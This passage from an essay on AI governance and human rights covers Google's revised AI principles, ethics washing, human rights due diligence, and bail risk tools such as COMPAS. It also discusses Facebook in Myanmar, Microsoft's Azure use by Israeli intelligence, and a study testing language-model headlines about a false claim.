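Google announced the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. It wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that democracies should lead in a global competition. It wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". The post did not mention the deleted exclusions.

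It has not restored them. In its next annual report, Google (2026) wrote that the principles as updated in 2025 still guide its work. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, while its researchers were protesting the deal, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

Google's classified AI contract with the Pentagon reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* adds that the parties agreed the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google has no veto. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* cautions that these details come from an anonymous source and that Google has not confirmed them. Staff protest had helped to end a military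 contract in 2018, but this deal went ahead. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned over it in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Google's case shows that a company can revoke its own principles. Google wrote in 2018 that its list "may evolve", so the list did not meet Wagner's demand for stable standards from the beginning. Google also lacked strong outside oversight. Munn recalls that the external advisory council it announced in 2019 had no power to stop a project.

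The evidence of intent is weaker. The timing suggests that Google published the principles partly to calm its staff and the public, but it also gave up a contract. The exclusions may have had some effect, since a company has little reason to delete a promise that never constrains it. Google may have been sincere when it made the promise and dropped it later because its interests changed.

### From the abuse of ethics to human rights law

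Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, offered their approach as a way to stop ethics washing. They call AI ethics an "empty vessel" for which anyone, including the technology industry, can supply the content they prefer. They also object that most ethics codes aren't connected to any particular kind of political community, whereas protecting human rights is part of what makes a state a constitutional democracy.

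Their alternative has three parts. In design, engineers treat human rights as requirements and adapt the methods they already use to build and test safe systems. In deliberation, the people a system may affect help decide what it should do. In oversight, an independent authority checks the result and can investigate and punish violations.

Suppose a city wants AI to rank applicants for public housing. Developers would set limits on unequal treatment of ethnic groups before writing the software, then test it against them. Applicants and tenants would debate which needs should count most, and whether the city should use such a system at all. Developers would keep records that let an inspector reconstruct why the system gave a family a low rank. Yeung and colleagues concede that much of this needs further research, and that human rights standards would address many but not all of the concerns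 now discussed as AI ethics.

Their scheme would make ethics washing much harder, but only partly because of human rights law. That law provides more definite content, which the independent authority enforces. A legislature could also give the authority power to enforce a detailed ethics code. Without the authority, a developer could ignore the human rights requirements as easily as Google dropped its list. The abuse of ethics is therefore a more direct argument for outside enforcement than for human rights law.

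Other critics accept that companies abuse ethics, but they propose different remedies. Munn thinks AI principles are meaningless because their terms are vague, isolated because the industry and its training largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. He recommends "AI justice", which examines the social inequalities around a system, along with practical measures such as audits and better documentation of data, backed by lawsuits, fines and bans. Metzinger wanted binding rules with full democratic legitimacy, but also more ethics. He proposed spending 12.5 percent of the investment on a European ethics hub and a network across all European universities.

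Munn also argues that principles are dangerous because they take money and expertise away from more useful work. He does not measure how much they take. The EU guidelines are a counterexample, since the AI Act later drew on them.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned against a related mistake in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). Companies reduce ethics to boards and codes that serve their interests, and some critics then dismiss moral philosophy as if it were only those boards and codes. Bietti argues that people need moral reasoning to compare policies, including legal ones. Human rights lawyers also need it, such as when they weigh patients' privacy against earlier diagnoses.

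Companies can abuse human rights language too. In *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, Su (2022) sees a useful role for human rights law but warns that companies can co-opt it by turning rights into indicators and impact assessments. Meeting the indicators then becomes the goal, and the company can use the paperwork to defend itself against the people it harmed. A company may also assess a system in detail without asking whether anyone should build it. Su concludes that in some cases this approach is arguably as weak as a company's own ethics code.

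Google's revision is a small example of what Su describes. The company kept the words "international law and human rights" but removed its commitment to refuse projects that violate them.

Outside enforcement matters more than what a standard is called, because a company can revise its own principles but not the law. In 2021, Canadian privacy regulators ruled that the American company Clearview AI had broken privacy laws by carrying out mass surveillance with its facial recognition technology. Clearview argued that Canadian law did not apply to it, but the regulators rejected this.

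The charge of ethics washing applies to any standard that a company can interpret, monitor and change by itself, rather than to ethics as such. Such standards include human rights due diligence if nobody outside the company checks it.

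## Human rights due diligence applied to AI systems

The 2018 proposals ask companies that build AI to carry out human rights due diligence. In practice, a company that tries this will soon have difficulty working out which effects come from its AI and which already existed.

### Comparing an institution before and after AI

No criminal court fully respects the rights of defendants, with or without software. Raso and colleagues therefore propose a method with two steps:

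1. *Establish the baseline.* The assessor records how the institution affects human rights without AI, for better and worse, including whether people can get mistakes corrected.
2. *Identify what AI changes.* If the institution's record improves, AI has had a positive effect, even if the institution still violates rights. If the record gets worse, the effect is negative.

An AI system can affect human rights through its training data, which may carry old biases into new decisions, and through its design, since engineers choose what the system optimises and which variables it considers. It also interacts with its surroundings in ways nobody foresaw. An assessment before launch can examine the data and the design, but some effects of these interactions may go undetected even once the system is running.

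Raso and colleagues apply the method to software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, which courts use to decide on bail, sentences and parole. For the baseline, they consider judges who had almost unlimited discretion and could be swayed by racism or fatigue, and the questionnaires that statisticians had been developing since the 1920s. Some questionnaires asked for subjective judgements, such as whether a person behaved antisocially, so two officials could score the same defendant differently. It was unclear whether the questionnaires had helped or harmed defendants overall.

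The evidence on newer tools conflicted. A proof-of-concept study in New York City used machine learning to decide which defendants should get bail. It suggested that the city could hold 40 percent fewer people in pretrial detention with no increase in crime, or cut crime by 25 percent while jailing the same number. The number of Black and Hispanic people in jail would fall significantly.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts used in bail and sentencing decisions. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 45 percent of Black offenders high risk, against 23 percent of white offenders. Yet its predictions of who would reoffend were about equally accurate for the two groups, at 63 percent for Black offenders and 59 percent for white offenders.

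A tool that predicts reoffending can be equally accurate for two groups by some measures and still make more harmful mistakes about one of them. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people in group A reoffend, and 300 out of 1,000 in group B. In both groups, the tool labels 70 percent of the reoffenders high risk, and 70 percent of the people it labels high risk do reoffend. In group A, it labels 500 people high risk, and 150 of them do not reoffend, which is 30 percent of all the people in the group who do not reoffend. In group B, it labels 300 people high risk, and 90 of them do not reoffend, which is about 13 percent of those who do not reoffend.

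Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that, except in special cases, no risk score can meet several reasonable definitions of fairness at once. An assessor therefore has to decide which definition the right to equality requires, and the two-step method does not settle this. The reoffending rates may also be misleading, since police watch some minority neighbourhoods more closely and so record more crime there.

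Because the method considers different people separately, it can show that one system both helps and harms the same right. A risk tool may protect the liberty of many low-risk defendants by keeping them out of jail, while its errors send more members of a minority to jail. Raso and colleagues judged the effect on liberty positive for low-risk defendants and the effect on equality uncertain. They expected such tools to harm the right to a fair hearing, because companies keep their algorithms secret and defendants cannot challenge a score that nobody can explain.

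These figures date from 2018 or earlier, and later research makes the New York result look optimistic. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. Defendants with high scores got longer sentences and those with low scores got shorter ones, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges were lenient to young defendants despite their high scores, and seemed to use the scores less over time. The New York figures show what could happen if courts followed an algorithm, whereas the Virginia judges were free to ignore it.

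In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was no more accurate or fair than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

Comparison with the past helps determine whether AI caused a problem, but it sets a low standard where the past was bad. If a tool halved the number of people a court wrongly detains, that would look like progress by this method. Yet the people still wrongly detained would have as strong a claim to a fair hearing as before, even though other defendants had benefited.

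### What companies should do, and the limits Raso and colleagues saw

Access Now's 2018 report turned due diligence into more specific instructions for companies. Andersen adapted them from the Toronto Declaration and added steps on accountability:

- **Identify harm.** Companies should look for indirect and non-financial harm as well as direct harm, and consult affected groups and independent experts. If the customer is a government, both the company and the government should assess the system.
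- **Prevent harm and track the results.** They should correct faults in the data or the model and submit high-risk systems to independent audits. They should halt deployment wherever the risk of violations is too high or impossible to mitigate.
- **Publish.** They should disclose the risks they found and technical details, including samples of the training data.
- **Accept responsibility.** Contracts should divide duties clearly between vendor and client, and people should have a clear way to complain and seek redress.

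The instruction to halt deployment goes beyond most ethics principles, because it means some products should not be sold in some places. A company that could not stop its risk tool from mislabelling Black defendants would have to keep it out of the courts. But the company still decides how much risk is too much. An outside auditor could make a bad decision more embarrassing, but could not prevent it. Following the advice on publishing also requires care, since samples of a court tool's training data could expose people's criminal records.

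Raso and colleagues were encouraged that many of the largest AI developers already had systems that trigger due diligence, but they named three obstacles.

Many AI developers are unaware of their human rights responsibility or remote from the people their products affect. Small start-ups often do not know about due diligence, although their software can spread quickly. Other developers sell a general tool that customers train on their own data, so they may know little about its eventual use. In 2018, for example, the US government's use of Microsoft's facial recognition technology caused controversy while the government was separating migrant children from their parents. Raso and colleagues speculated that Microsoft could not have foreseen this when it signed the contract, and concluded that due diligence has to continue after a sale.

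Another obstacle is that the effects of AI on human rights are hard to foresee. Such effects are difficult to predict even for ordinary products, and developers of machine learning systems may not understand their own systems' output. Companies would therefore need new ways to measure whether a system helps or harms people's rights.

The last problem is that nobody knows what an effective remedy would look like. If a person applies to ten lenders that use algorithms and three offer credit, the applicant might never suspect that any of the seven that refused had discriminated. To prove it, the applicant would need an expert to examine algorithms protected as trade secrets, and the case might cost more than it could win. Complaint systems, which work best when a few people suffer serious harm, work badly when an algorithm does a little harm to a great many people, because hardly anyone has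 reason to complain.

Raso and colleagues point out that economic rights are harder still. If a company's AI puts thousands of people out of work, it clearly affects the right to work, but existing standards do not specify how the company should respond.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's military began a campaign of ethnic cleansing against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. The campaign led to more than 10,000 deaths and 730,000 refugees, according to *Human rights due diligence within the tech sector* (Reynolds, 2020). A UN fact-finding mission later described how officials, officers and monks had used Facebook to spread fabricated stories about the Rohingya.

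Facebook paid the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility) to assess its effects on human rights in Myanmar, but BSR kept editorial control. BSR carried out its *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018) from May to September 2018, and Facebook published it in November. BSR's staff visited Myanmar twice, consulted about 60 people there and interviewed Facebook employees.

BSR's assessment found that Facebook had about 20 million users in Myanmar but no staff there. It credited Facebook with greatly expanding free expression, but found that the platform had also become useful to people who wanted to incite violence. Harassment was driving activists, women and minorities to censor themselves. People in Myanmar mostly approved of Facebook's content rules but thought the company enforced them badly, and local organisations had been raising concerns since 2012. One interviewee complained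 that Facebook seemed to have "outsourced the job to us".

BSR did not investigate specific violations, and its scope did not include judging how well Facebook's policies worked in practice. According to Lawfare, the assessment somewhat downplayed Facebook's responsibility. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and disagreed with news reports that had treated it as an admission of fault.

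The most detailed criticism came from Latonero, who had recommended human rights impact assessments for AI in 2018. Latonero and Agarwal (2021), in *Human Rights Impact Assessments for AI*, concluded that BSR had not adequately assessed the most important effects of Facebook's product. Companies had developed their usual assessment methods in industries such as mining and clothing, but an assessment of AI also has to examine how the system performs technically and how the company makes money from it. It should start early, continue throughout the product's life, and include people with technical and local knowledge.

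BSR's recommendations support this criticism. The assessment describes Facebook's News Feed as a series of posts that an algorithm ranks for each user. But its main recommendations mention AI only as a way to find banned posts. The closest they come to addressing the ranking algorithm is advice to research how hate speech was distributed in Myanmar.

BSR started work on the assessment in May 2018, about nine months after the military campaign began and roughly six years after the first warnings. This was far too late to prevent the violence. It was also some four months before the UN mission's detailed report of September, although Latonero and Agarwal write that Facebook commissioned the assessment after UN investigators had found genocide.

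Warofka (2018) agreed in Facebook's response, *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, that the company had not done enough before 2018. Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who spoke Myanmar's languages, and it now removed false information that could contribute to imminent violence. Between July and September 2018, it acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech. It had found 63 percent of these before anyone reported them, up from 13 percent at the end of 2017.

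That percentage covers only posts that Facebook acted on, so it is weak evidence of how much hate speech remained. Many of the changes also began before BSR finished its assessment, including Facebook's ban on 20 military individuals and organisations in August 2018.

Some later steps match the recommendations. Facebook created a human rights director position in 2019 and adopted a corporate human rights policy in 2021, according to Opinio Juris' *On Facebook's Commitment to Human Rights, and the Right to a Remedy* (2021). By August 2020, Facebook had begun giving preserved data to UN investigators, according to an update by Warofka.

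BSR's assessment of Facebook in Myanmar was weakest on remedy. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that contributes to harm should help to repair it. BSR's main recommendations did not include compensation for the Rohingya. BSR did recommend that Facebook help local organisations raise awareness of how victims could seek a remedy.

Facebook disclosed less about the assessments it commissioned later. It published BSR's full report on Myanmar, but in May 2020 it released only executive summaries for Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka, according to BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020). A summary makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the assessors examined the right things.

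### Microsoft and Israeli military surveillance

A company that sells a general tool may not be able to see what customers do with it. Microsoft faced this problem when it reviewed how the Israeli military used its services. In May 2025, after months of protest by employees and others, it published the results of a first review, for which it had interviewed dozens of employees and hired an outside firm. Microsoft said it had found no evidence to date that anyone had used its Azure cloud and AI products to target or harm people in Gaza, but it acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

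On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The system had been running since 2022. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling.

On 25 September, during that review, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that it had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions and services involved because its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. It continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

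Microsoft had more leverage here than the Guiding Principles assume many suppliers have, and used it within two months of the news report. But its first review had missed the problem. The second review relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts and emails, because the company had promised not to look at customers' data. Smith thanked the *Guardian* for information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself.

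Customer privacy is also a human rights concern, so having cloud companies read everything they store is hardly a solution. But a company could ask more questions before selling storage and AI to a surveillance agency, and it could investigate a sudden increase in storage without opening any files. In this case, as in Myanmar, people outside the company raised the alarm, and the company changed course after the harm had begun. Disabling the services was not a remedy for the Palestinians whose calls the unit had recorded, since it neither informed nor compensated them.

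### Turning the Guiding Principles into tests

In October 2025 researchers proposed a way to check for some human rights risks before a company or its customers start using a model. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, adapted the Guiding Principles' three tests of severity, under the names *scale* (how grave), *scope* (how many people) and *remediability*. Like BSR, they added *likelihood*. Their framework has three stages:

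1. Choose a task in which the model's output could affect people's rights.
2. Design measurements for the scale, scope and likelihood of the harm. Remediability depends on the people using the model, so the tests of its output leave it out.
3. Interpret the results for each right, now taking remediability into account.

Researchers applied human rights due diligence to news headlines written by language models, focusing on the rights of access to information and freedom of thought. They collected articles from outlets across the political spectrum about Donald Trump's false claim, made during a presidential debate in September 2024, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They then asked five language models to write headlines for the articles, using 12 versions of the instructions.

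Of the headlines, 53.3 percent clearly stated that the claim was false, 28.2 percent discredited it indirectly, and 18.5 percent did not correct it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best, failing to correct the claim in 13.8 percent of its headlines, and Meta's LLaMA 4 Maverick did worst, at 24.8 percent. But 72.8 percent of the headlines in which Claude failed to correct the claim referred to Haitians' ethnicity, the highest rate of the five models. A model that makes fewer mistakes can therefore be more likely to single out a vulnerable group when it does make one.

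To assess effects on freedom of thought, the researchers measured whether the models changed a headline's political slant. The models significantly exaggerated the original slant in 3 percent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 percent. All five models mentioned ethnicity more often than the original headlines did.

The final ratings depend heavily on judgement. Raman and colleagues rated the likelihood of harm to freedom of thought as high, although significant changes in slant were rare. The frequent references to ethnicity may justify this, but another assessor could reasonably have chosen a lower rating. The category of uncorrected headlines is also broad. It includes one about a mayor managing a growing Haitian population "amid Springfield controversy", which does not repeat the false claim.

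The researchers classified all the headlines with a keyword method that agreed with human labels about 79 percent of the time. The best and worst models differed by only 11 percentage points in how often they failed to correct the claim, so measurement error makes the exact ranking uncertain. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that results from one American news story in English may not apply to medicine, law or other countries. They also warn that companies could use the framework for public relations without making real changes.

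Even so, this kind of test addresses part of what went wrong in Myanmar. A newsroom could run it before letting a model write headlines, and repeat it whenever the model changed. A social media company could similarly test whether its ranking algorithm promotes hatred of a minority. The test would have helped Microsoft much less, because the harm in that case came from what a customer chose to collect and store, which no test of a model's output would reveal.
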